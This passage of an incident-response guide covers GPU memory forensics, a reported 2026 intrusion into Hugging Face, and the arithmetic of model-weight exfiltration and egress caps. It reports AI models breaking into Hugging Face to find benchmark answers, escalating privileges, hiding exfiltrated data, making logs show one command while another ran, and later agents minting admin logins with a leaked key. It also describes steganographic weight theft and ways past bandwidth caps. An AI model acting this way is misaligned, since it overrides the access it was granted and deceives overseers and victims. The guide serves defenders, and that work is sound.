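Responders can't save the memory of every machine. A large server's 2 TB of host memory takes 17 minutes to copy, and eight 80 GB GPUs add 640 GB, which raises the time to 22 minutes. Copying all 64 machines of the 512-GPU run would produce about 169 TB. It makes more sense to copy the machines with signs of compromise, and one or two that look clean for comparison. Responders can block egress before copying, since this leaves memory intact.

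### What researchers can recover from GPU memory

An ordinary copy of a server's memory leaves out the memory on its GPUs. Nvidia distributes a utility that suspends a GPU program and moves its data into host memory, where an ordinary copy will include it. However, a team has to test this on its own systems before an incident.

Most of the relevant research is written from the attacker's perspective. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) recovered raw images from GPU memory by using similarities within each image. This is harder than recovering them from ordinary memory, because a GPU keeps no description of an image alongside its data.

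*GPUBreach* (2026) did something similar with language models. The attacker shares a GPU with a victim who is running a model, and can read all of the GPU's memory. For each layer, the attack calculates the average weight, the spread of the weights and the share that are zero, then compares the results with fingerprints of known models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Versions of Llama 2 scored 0.99 against the Llama 2 fingerprint and −0.20 against Llama 3. Fine-tuned versions scored the same as the model they came from, so these statistics identify a family of models but don't distinguish a company's own version from the public one. *GPUBreach* leaves recovering a working model from the copied memory to future research.

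A responder could use the same comparison to find out what kind of model an intruder was running on a stolen GPU, but neither work tested this on a compromised cluster. If there is only time to copy either GPU memory or host memory, host memory is the better choice. Listing the programs that hold GPU memory, and how much each one holds, takes seconds and is always worthwhile. The list can expose a miner that a dashboard misses, and Ray's dashboard missed one in the second ShadowRay wave.

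### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The most thoroughly documented intrusion into machine-learning infrastructure happened at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models internally, with their usual refusals reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws. Both companies believe that the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

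On 27 July Hugging Face followed with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions that investigators were able to recover from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions (44%) fell on Saturday 11 July.

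The intruder entered that Saturday through the workers that process uploaded datasets. It published a dataset whose files directed the worker to read from its own disk, and the worker returned the contents, including the secrets in its environment variables. Hugging Face had a list of approved addresses from which datasets could load data, which Elastic notes had blocked earlier attempts, but the list covered only remote addresses. Later the same day, a second flaw in the same loader let the intruder run commands on the worker.

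From there the intruder spread mostly by using identities with too many rights. The worker could obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on, and the intruder used them to request tokens for other service accounts. One of these accounts belonged to a storage component that could create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no policy stopped it from creating one with access to the host's entire disk. The intruder also read a single stored secret that contained 136 keys, including one for the company's private network and a credential for the tool staff used to reach their clusters.

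That last credential did the most damage because all the clusters shared it and, noze reports, a set-up error had put its account in the group with full administrator rights. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI calculates that the models went from running code in one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

### Alerts without an alarm

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack. According to noze, nobody connected the alerts or raised their priority while the attack was under way. breached.company reports instead that the software connected the alerts correctly but rated their combined severity too low. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that correlating the signals exposed the compromise.

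The second version fits the company's remedies better. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the warning existed over the weekend but didn't reach anyone who could act on it. The two failures need different repairs, since better correlation software wouldn't have helped if nobody read its output until Monday.

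The security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. It then closed both flaws in the dataset loader, removed the intruder's programs, and began replacing many more credentials than those it knew were stolen. Hugging Face also blocked containers from requesting their host machine's cloud credentials.

The rebuild was larger than the first notice implied. That notice mentioned rebuilding "the compromised nodes", but iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The models had scattered harmless practice code from the benchmark around the network, and it closely resembled real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. When responders couldn't tell whether they had found practice code or a real rootkit, they rebuilt the machine.

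This rule was sensible, even though following it must have meant wiping many clean machines. If rebuilding a machine takes $300 of staff time and missing a rootkit would lead to a second incident costing $1 million, rebuilding is worthwhile whenever the chance of a rootkit exceeds 0.03%.

### What the intruder touched at Hugging Face

Press accounts often give the damage as five datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that this figure covers only customer content. Hugging Face found that the intruder had opened five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the benchmark. The intrusion itself reached much further, as the accounts of the two companies show when put together:

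| | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| Read | Five customer datasets, an internal database, records of searches on the dataset server, stored secrets |
| Copied out | Four private code repositories, archives of benchmark material |
| Controlled | 41 dataset workers, at least one whole machine, one or more clusters |
| Changed | One private code repository, through a proposed edit that nobody accepted |
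| Tried and failed | The main production database, 84 requests to credential and key stores |
| No sign of change | Public models, datasets, hosted applications and packages |

This table still omits some disagreements between sources. OpenAI reports that the intruder gained administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged container in another, while breached.company reports that the intruder held administrator rights on two clusters within one second. The intruder reached one or two clusters, but the stolen credential could open about 54 destinations, so Hugging Face had to examine all of them.

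Two accounts also disagree about what the number 181 counts. According to noze, the intruder reached 181 devices on the private network, while breached.company treats the 181 as entries the intruder had added to that network. Responders would have 181 machines to inspect if noze is right, but 181 entries to delete if breached.company is right.

A code repository's current state may not show what an intruder did there earlier. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI's records show that the models modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change, and caused an automatic build to run their code. Somebody then closed the request and deleted the branch without releasing anything. A reviewer who looked only at the current repository would find no unauthorised branch, but the build system had still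 run the intruder's code, so the credentials available to that build belong in the scope of the investigation.

Dubach recommends reporting access, modification and publication in separate sentences. The intruder obtained write access to Hugging Face's code and made a change, but published nothing through the company's software releases. Only publication would have put other organisations at risk.

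### How Hugging Face read the logs

The logs held 17,600 actions, too many for any team to read by hand during the response, so Hugging Face gave them to AI agents. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real effects from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the days the usual methods would have taken.

Hugging Face began its investigation with commercial models that run on their developers' servers. It had to send them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and their safety filters blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on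 its own machines.

The refusals are hard to avoid entirely, because a request to explain attack code looks the same whether it comes from a victim or from an attacker who wants to improve the code. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against such safeguards. A filter that accepted anyone's claim to be a responder would be useless, but developers can check defenders' identities beforehand, as OpenAI does in a programme it opened to Hugging Face after the incident. Security teams should apply to such a programme before an incident.

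Even with permission, sending raw logs to an outside company gives it every password and key in them. For Hugging Face, a second advantage of GLM-5.2 was that none of this material left its own systems. A self-hosted model therefore seems the better default for raw logs, and hosted models can supplement it once the team has revoked the exposed keys. The self-hosted model needs GPUs outside the affected cluster, and someone has to test it on realistic attack logs before an emergency.

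### Secrets that a plain search missed

Hugging Face's logs contained the intruder's messages, but not in a readable form. Before sending data, the models compressed it, split it into pieces and scrambled it with a key. Compression and scrambling remove the patterns that search tools use to find secrets, such as a fixed prefix followed by forty letters and digits.

A plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. They found the rest by working out the encoding with GLM-5.2's help, reversing it and searching again. Most of the additional secrets were login tokens, according to breached.company. If the first search had found 30 keys and the second 120, a team that stopped after the first would have revoked 30 and announced that it had replaced all exposed credentials, while the other 90 still worked.

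Responders can decode such traffic only if they have the key or can work it out. The models had left encryption keys behind, along with other traces, and Elastic lists this carelessness as typical of an automated intruder. A more careful intruder would leave less that responders could decode, so the victim would have to revoke every credential the compromised machines could read.

### Checking the work of an AI analyst

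Models make mistakes when they help investigate an incident. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied the behaviour of OpenAI's models during the incident and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. breached.company puts the cost at roughly $400,000 over six days and reports that the investigators found the agents "often unreliable" and that some adopted the point of view of the models they were meant to examine.

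A team can check a sample by hand, but a clean sample doesn't rule out errors in the rest. If a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen actions that the AI marked as harmless and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce a clean sample of that size only about 5% of the time. Among 17,600 actions, though, a 1% error rate would still mean 176 errors. People should therefore check every action that involves a credential or a change of permissions, and sample the rest.

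The logs can also be false. METR found that in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts, the models had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The same caution applies to any log that an intruder can write to. Hugging Face compared the commands it had recovered with its own platform's logs, which is the right test because the intruder would have had to falsify both in the same way to avoid detection.

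### Evidence from outside the victim's systems

Much of what Hugging Face learned about the intrusion came from a poorly protected server belonging to a customer of another company. The models had used the server as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. According to Schneier's quotation of the timeline, investigators used those logs to reconstruct the models' actions, then matched them with events on their own systems.

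On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the models' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's internal server name and one outside storage account had also turned up in both investigations. These matches established that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The figures of 41 workers and four downloaded repositories come from OpenAI's August report.

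The third source was a set of public Hugging Face repositories where the models had stored tools and stolen files. A threat-monitoring team found two of these repositories. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by that team, lists 544 objects. The team retrieved 510 of them (94%), but they cover only 8 hours and 36 minutes (8%) of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

The files included a database password with no expiry date and a cloud credential that worked for several hours after the models had uploaded it. Other people could have copied both, so responders have to consider whether a second intruder found the stolen credentials and used them. Something similar happened inside OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running a different model found a signing key that the earlier agents had left in a readable cache. The later agents used it to create new administrator logins.

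Few victims will have such good evidence, because criminals don't publish technical reports and the servers they attack from are usually in another country and out of reach. Asking the hosting companies involved to preserve their logs still takes little effort, but the request has to go out within days, before the logs are routinely deleted.

### "We found no evidence of access"

Companies use the phrase "found no evidence" in almost every early notice. It can mean that investigators searched complete records, or that they had no records to search. In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. That claim is weak because it depends on how likely anyone was to notice tampering. The company also said it had verified that its software packages were clean, which is a stronger claim because the packages matched their expected digests.

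Fireworks said in its first notice that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or models, but a later notice reported access to both. Hugging Face was more careful, saying on 16 July that it hadn't finished assessing whether customer data was affected.

The value of the sentence depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks at the logs, that the intruder read a particular store. Let *c* be the coverage, the probability that the investigators would have found a trace if the intruder had read the store. Assume that the logs never show an access that didn't happen.

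Imagine 100 intrusions with *p* = 50% and *c* = 90%. In 50 of them the intruder reads the store, and investigators find the trace in 45. In the other 50 the intruder doesn't read it. Investigators thus report no evidence in 55 cases, and in 5 of those the intruder had read the store, which is about 9%. In general, the probability of access after finding no evidence is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

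| Coverage | If access seemed 10% likely | If 50% likely | If 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

If there are no logs, the statement "we found no evidence of access" is true but doesn't make access any less likely. When the intruder is known to have had a key to the store and a reason to want its contents, even logs with 90% coverage that show no access leave the chance of access near one half.

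The plain search for secrets at Hugging Face had at most 25% coverage. If a key had a 50% chance of having been stolen, not finding it in that search would have lowered the probability only to 43%. If decoding the traffic raised coverage to 95%, not finding the key would lower the probability to about 5%.

Coverage is usually a product of several factors. Suppose read logging was on for 80% of the files, the logs survive for 30 of the 40 days the intruder was present, and a reviewer recognises 90% of malicious reads. Coverage is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54%. If the review finds nothing, a 50% prior probability of access falls only to about 32%. This calculation assumes that the intruder was equally likely to read any file on any day. Real coverage is lower if the intruder deleted logs or did most of the reading in the first ten days, which the surviving logs don't cover.

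Small doubts also add up across many stores. If investigators are 95% sure, for each of twenty stores, that the intruder did not read it, and the doubts are independent, there is a 64% chance that the intruder read at least one. In practice the doubts overlap, since one missing log often affects several stores, but a claim about "our systems" is still much less certain than the same claim about one store.

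A useful statement about what an intruder accessed names the store, the period, the logs and the kind of access those logs would record. Hugging Face's finding on its internal dataset database comes close. According to Dubach, the company found no bulk extraction and no writes from the machines it examined, and noze adds that the evidence was network flow records. Such records show how much data moved and between which machines, so they can rule out the transfer of a whole large database but are of little use for detecting the copying of a few rows. OpenAI's report describes a 16 MB private archive that the models encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset, and a transfer of that size would hardly stand out.

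A team can measure its coverage before an incident by having colleagues read twenty marked files over several weeks, using ordinary credentials from unusual places. Investigators then search the logs without knowing which files to look for. If they find eighteen, the estimated coverage is 90%, though with only twenty trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If there was an even chance that an intruder had accessed a particular store, finding no evidence of access would lower that probability to somewhere between 1% and 24%.

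## Whether model weights or training data were copied out

Storage logs can show that an intruder opened a model file, but the owner also needs to know whether the intruder copied it out. Isolating the compromised worker ends the intruder's access if they only read the file there, but not if they sent the whole file to another computer, where they can run the model for as long as they like.

### Four events that people call model theft

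The phrase "model theft" covers four events that leave different evidence and need different responses.

| Event | What the other party has afterwards | Where the evidence is | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | A model to run offline | Storage logs, network flow records | Nothing, once a complete and readable copy is out |
| Imitating the model (distillation) | Answers on which to train another model | Account and request records | Closing the accounts, though the answers are gone |
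| Using the model without permission | Answers to their own requests | Key and request records | Revoking the key or adding a login |
| Taking training data | Documents, and the personal details in them | Storage logs, notices from suppliers | Nothing, for the copies already taken |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of distilling Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. In September, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments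 that models read and write) from American models. Computer Weekly adds that the American developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

A team investigating distillation will find no malware, because the requests were made through the provider's normal service. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs identified by government agencies, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies also suggest giving suspected users less detailed reasoning or secretly moving them to a weaker model. A customer who was wrongly suspected would then be paying for worse answers, with no way of finding out why.

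Distillation doesn't normally yield the original model's weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) mentions two partial exceptions from earlier research, in which queries alone revealed the exact weights of a simple classifier and of a language model's final layer. It also notes that imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original.

Attackers who find a model with no login can use it without permission. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected model service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their entire working instructions. They wanted the model to scan for targets, steal databases and install miners for up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone.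 The owner of a real endpoint in that position would lose computing time but not the weights. The request logs would contain the attackers' plan, so responders should save them before closing the endpoint.

### Claude Mythos: use without a copy

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. Later that month the company confirmed that it was investigating unauthorised access to the model through a vendor's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

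The users were a small group from a private online forum, one of whom worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a breach at another company, Mercor, to find where the model was running, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove it had access (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group guessed the model's location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. The group reportedly asked the model only for harmless things, such as simple websites, to avoid attracting attention.

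Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same incident, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* doesn't connect the two. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

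The published accounts describe people sending requests to a model that stayed on Anthropic's side. Tom's Hardware wrote that the breach "may have exposed a number of Anthropic's proprietary AI models", which a reader could take to mean that the model files had leaked. Because the model stayed on Anthropic's side, 90 minutes was enough to contain the breach. If the group had copied the weights, it would still have an unfiltered Mythos, and closing the flaw would have protected only the next model.

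### Mercor: data taken from a supplier

Mercor recruits people whose feedback AI companies use to train models. A group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, and another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor. Tom's Hardware reports that the intruders allegedly took about 4 TB of data, including job candidates' profiles and personal information. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

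None of the reports mentions stolen model weights. But Mercor also handled data from the companies that build models, and the Mythos group's success suggests that some of the leaked data described those companies' systems. A customer of a breached supplier should therefore ask which files leaked and whether they revealed names, addresses or procedures that would help someone find its models. Those details can still be changed, unlike most of what leaked about the candidates.

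### How long a copy takes to leave

A model's size and the speed of the connection set the minimum time for copying it out. For *N* parameters (another word for weights), *b* bytes per parameter and a link of *r* bits per second, the time in seconds is

*t* = *N* × *b* × 8 / *r*.

A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, takes up 810 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. That is 6.48 trillion bits, at 8 bits per byte, so copying it out at 1 billion bits per second takes 6,480 seconds, or 1.8 hours. Many operators store weights at 4 bits each to save memory, and an intruder could copy that version in a quarter of the time.

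| Link speed | 2 bytes per weight (810 GB) | 4 bits per weight (203 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 11 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 18 hours | 4.5 hours |

A transfer can go only as fast as the slowest point on its route, which may be the intruder's own server, and it loses some capacity to overhead and other traffic. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state, so the time to plan for is that of copying the weights alone, not a full checkpoint, which is seven times as large. By the same arithmetic, the 4 TB from Mercor would have taken about nine hours to copy at 1 Gbit/s.

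Confusing bits with bytes changes an estimated transfer time by a factor of eight, and specialists make this mistake too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1 TB model could be copied out in about a day through "1000Gb" of daily traffic. That is correct for 1,000 gigabytes, but "Gb" is the abbreviation for gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day the transfer would take eight days.

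### When containment can still succeed

Let *d* be the time from the first byte of the transfer to the alarm, and *i* the time from the alarm until the last connection to the thief closes. By then the thief has received *r* × (*d* + *i*) bits. If the file has *M* bits, the copy is incomplete only when *r* × (*d* + *i*) is less than *M*. Dividing by *r* gives the condition for containment:

*d* + *i* < *M* / *r* = *t*.

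Detection plus isolation must take less time than the transfer.

The same condition limits how fast a connection an owner can allow, since *r* has to stay below *M* / (*d* + *i*). A team that reacts in 40 minutes, as the hospitals in New Mexico did, could interrupt the theft of an 810 GB file at any speed below 2.7 Gbit/s, if the alarm came with the first byte. If the response took 28 hours, as it did at Fugaku, the link would have to stay below 64 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home connections.

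Teams can easily overestimate how much time they have to stop an intruder from copying a whole file. Copying may begin well before the first alert and continue for some time after somebody enters a firewall rule. An intruder who took 60% of the file on Monday and comes back on Thursday needs only the remaining 40%.

Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For an 810 GB model, each server would send 81 MB, which takes 6.5 seconds at 100 Mbit/s and wouldn't stand out on any one machine. Alarms and limits on outbound data therefore have to cover the cluster's total as well as each server.

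An incomplete copy of a model is worth much less than a complete one, and Brown and colleagues base their analysis on that assumption. A language model passes its input through all of its layers in turn, so the first 60% of the layers wouldn't give a thief a model that is 60% as good. How much a thief could repair depends on the size and position of the missing part, which can't be determined from the phrase "incomplete models" in Fireworks's notice.

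Training data has no such threshold. If a thief copies half of a customer database, the customers in that half are harmed as much as if the whole database had been stolen. Stopping the transfer sooner reduces the number of customers affected, but it doesn't protect those whose records have already been copied.

### Working backwards from the traffic

After an intrusion, investigators can test whether a complete model could have been copied out by dividing the total unexplained outgoing traffic during the intrusion, in bits, by the number of weights. The result is the largest number of bits per weight that the thief could have taken.

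| Unexplained traffic | Bits per weight (405 billion weights) | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 810 GB | 16 | An exact copy |
| 203 GB | 4 | A copy in a format that operators commonly use |
| 58 GB | 1.15 | Possibly a working copy, after repair |
| 30 GB | 0.6 | Possibly a damaged copy |
| 3 GB | 0.06 | Almost certainly no usable copy |

The lower rows are based on Brown and colleagues' compression experiments. Most model compression methods have to keep the model fast enough to serve users. A thief can accept a version that takes a lot of compute to repair, because the repair happens later on the thief's own machines. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it further on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.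 At 0.58 bits per weight, it still scored 48.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

These results are for a very small model, and a larger one did worse. Compressing a model with seven billion weights to 1.5 bits per weight lowered its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, though Brown and colleagues used much less training to repair it. Their claim of compression up to 100 times is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model resembled the originals, and they didn't test whether that model still worked. Investigators can reasonably treat compression to a sixteenth of the original size as a practical danger and compression to a hundredth as a remote possibility.

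Traffic records are a reliable test for copying only if they cover the whole period and every route, including downloads straight from a cloud provider's store. The store's read logs also help, because a thief has to read nearly every byte of a model to copy it, even if they then compress it. Compressing hundreds of gigabytes takes a lot of processor time and may leave large temporary files on the machine.

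Comparing the volume of unexplained outbound traffic with file sizes can rule out that a model was copied, but it can rarely rule this out for a dataset. Three gigabytes of unexplained traffic is too little to contain the 405-billion-parameter model but enough to contain hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

### Caps on outgoing traffic

Egress caps limit how fast data can leave a system, which slows the theft of model weights, whereas most other protections make the weights hard to reach. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Because weights are large and most legitimate traffic is small, security systems can detect a theft from unusual bandwidth use and block it. The caps were part of ASL-3, a set of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at skilled non-state attackers. Anthropic said it aimed to set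 the limits low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to copy out the weights before being discovered.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. This limit holds whatever the method of attack, which is unusual for a security measure.

Outbound bandwidth caps suit training clusters best. A cluster that sends out only progress figures and logs might work with 10 Mbit/s. At that rate, an 810 GB model would take seven and a half days to copy out, and a copy compressed to a sixteenth of that size would take 11 hours. The slowest team in the earlier examples might then stop the full-size transfer before it finished, and a team that answers its alerts overnight might stop the compressed one.

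A popular endpoint is harder to protect with an outbound data limit because the limit must leave room for its answers. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 3 TB a day in total. That is more than three times the size of the 810 GB model, and images or speech would raise the total many times over. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes keeping the most capable model behind a tighter limit and having it send only short answers to a weaker gateway model, which would write the full text for the user. Compressing the text before it leaves also allows a lower limit, since ordinary language compresses much better than weights do.

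Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections but allows the specific measures to change. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it has a working prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and that it now signs all internal traffic between its models and other systems. It also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The October update doesn't give a current rate for the egress caps, and Anthropic withholds some details of its defences to avoid helping attackers.

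An owner who can't afford all of this can still learn how data normally leaves its systems. Anthropic found that setting caps on outbound data forced it to do this, which helped it detect and respond to problems. Investigators need to know what normal traffic looks like before they can recognise traffic that has no explanation.

### What gets past a cap

Compression shortens the time a thief needs to copy a model out under a bandwidth cap. At a sixteenth of its size, the 810 GB model is 51 GB and can be copied out in under seven minutes at 1 Gbit/s, instead of 1.8 hours. An owner who set the cap based on the file's size on disk would have only a sixteenth of the expected time to respond. Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress by changing how they were trained, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%.

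A thief can also stay under the cap by taking the weights slowly. Someone who controls a serving machine can hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through accounts that look like customers' accounts. Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which fills 3.6 TB. They assumed that the thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data. With text alone, the accounts would collect 600 MB a day, and copying the whole file would take more than 16 years. Compressing the file 32 times would reduce that to about six months. If each account also received one picture a day, the theft would take about four months without compression and under four days with it.

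These figures depend heavily on how likely the owner is to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so a theft lasting six months succeeds 83% of the time. If monitoring raises the daily chance to 1%, the same theft succeeds only 15% of the time.

Rinberg and colleagues limit how much stolen data a compromised server can hide in a language model's answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, and the random choices come from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same weights and seed should choose nearly the same tokens, whereas a compromised server has to choose different ones to hide a message. On a model with 30 billion weights, checking the answers this way cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the original. A theft that would have taken one day would then take more than 200 days, and by then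 the model may be out of date. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a difference that matters to whoever has to review the alarms. The method also requires another copy of the weights on the checking server, which the owner has to protect as well.

Insiders may not need to evade the bandwidth cap, because an engineer whose job includes moving models between data centres already has permission to exceed it. In May 2025, the month it introduced the caps, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. Requiring two people to approve access to weights, which was one of the ASL-3 controls, protects against insiders better than any limit on bandwidth.

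Weights can be copied onto a physical device without crossing the network. An 810 GB file fits on a 1 TB portable drive and copies in about 14 minutes at 1 GB per second. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. Flow records would not show the theft of such a laptop, so investigators have to list where copies exist before making any calculation about the network.

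### RAND's security levels

Much of this work starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, on what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of attackers. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the report. Rinberg and colleagues describe the levels as follows.

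| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those powers |

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the others: a developer could "plausibly" claim such protection.

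*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first version came out in May, begins to turn the highest of these levels into a standard for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind a model, with 44 attack methods and five levels of its own. None of the arithmetic in this section applies to the loss of know-how, because a useful training method can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, unlike weights, which are files that an owner can count and lock up.

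Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. The policy does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone. For models that can automate AI research, the recommendation also covers employees with the highest level of access, whom the 2025 standard left out.

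The security levels are most useful to a responder as a guide to who the intruder might be. A cryptocurrency miner that arrived through an open port probably belongs to someone below SL3 who has no use for a frontier model. An intrusion that used unknown flaws, stayed hidden for several months and targeted the key store suggests a more capable attacker. In that case, it may be cautious to assume an even chance of theft before anyone reads the logs. The levels can't show whether a theft happened, and a system built to SL3 can still lose its weights through a careless backup.

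### What an owner can do after a copy has left

If the intruder copied only encrypted files, the owner may still be able to keep them unreadable. Well-run stores encrypt each model with a key that a separate key service protects, and programs must go through that service to open the file. Disabling the intruder's access to the service leaves the stolen copy unreadable. Responders should first check whether the intruder had already requested the key or reached a serving machine, which holds the decrypted weights in memory. The owner's backups may depend on the same key, so staff have to re-encrypt them with a new key before destroying the old one.

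If an attacker copied out readable weights, the owner should assume that the attacker is studying the model offline, without rate limits, filters or logs. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, where a criminal could use the weights to work out how to get a payment past it. Spam filters have the same problem. The bank should retrain the detector on different data and add checks that don't depend on it, without waiting to find out whether anyone is exploiting the copy. Chatbot developers should expect inputs that get around the stolen model's training to work on the live model too.

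A digest finds only exact copies, and the statistical comparison in *GPUBreach* can't distinguish a company's own version from the public model it was based on. A forensic watermark is better for tracing a copy, but the owner has to add it before the theft. Brown and colleagues' watermark consists of tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer, which together encode 128 bits about when and where the copy was made. If each server has its own mark, the mark in a recovered copy identifies the server it came from. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and the mark remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

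Brown and colleagues call their watermark effective, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. Their recipe for repairing a compressed model uses 50 million to a billion tokens, far more training than the watermark test did, so a mark that survives ordinary fine-tuning might not survive the theft they warn about. An owner also needs the suspect weights to read the watermark, and those are difficult to get if the thief only offers the model through an endpoint.

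When a stolen model appears on a public site, the owner can ask the host to remove it. This is worth doing quickly, because each download creates another copy that the owner would have to find. A takedown won't help if the thief never publishes the file, and its effect can be brief. The ShadowRay intruders returned to GitHub within two hours of a block.

The owner should also warn anyone the copy could hurt, because they can protect themselves only if they know about it. This includes people whose personal details the model may have memorised, who can then watch for fraud, as well as customers who supplied fine-tuning data and other companies that rely on the same detector. A warning can be useful well before the law requires one.

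### Whether the theft of weights can be contained

Many people in the field regard stolen weights as a loss that nobody can contain. The argument runs like this:

1. Whoever has a complete, readable copy of the weights can run the model.
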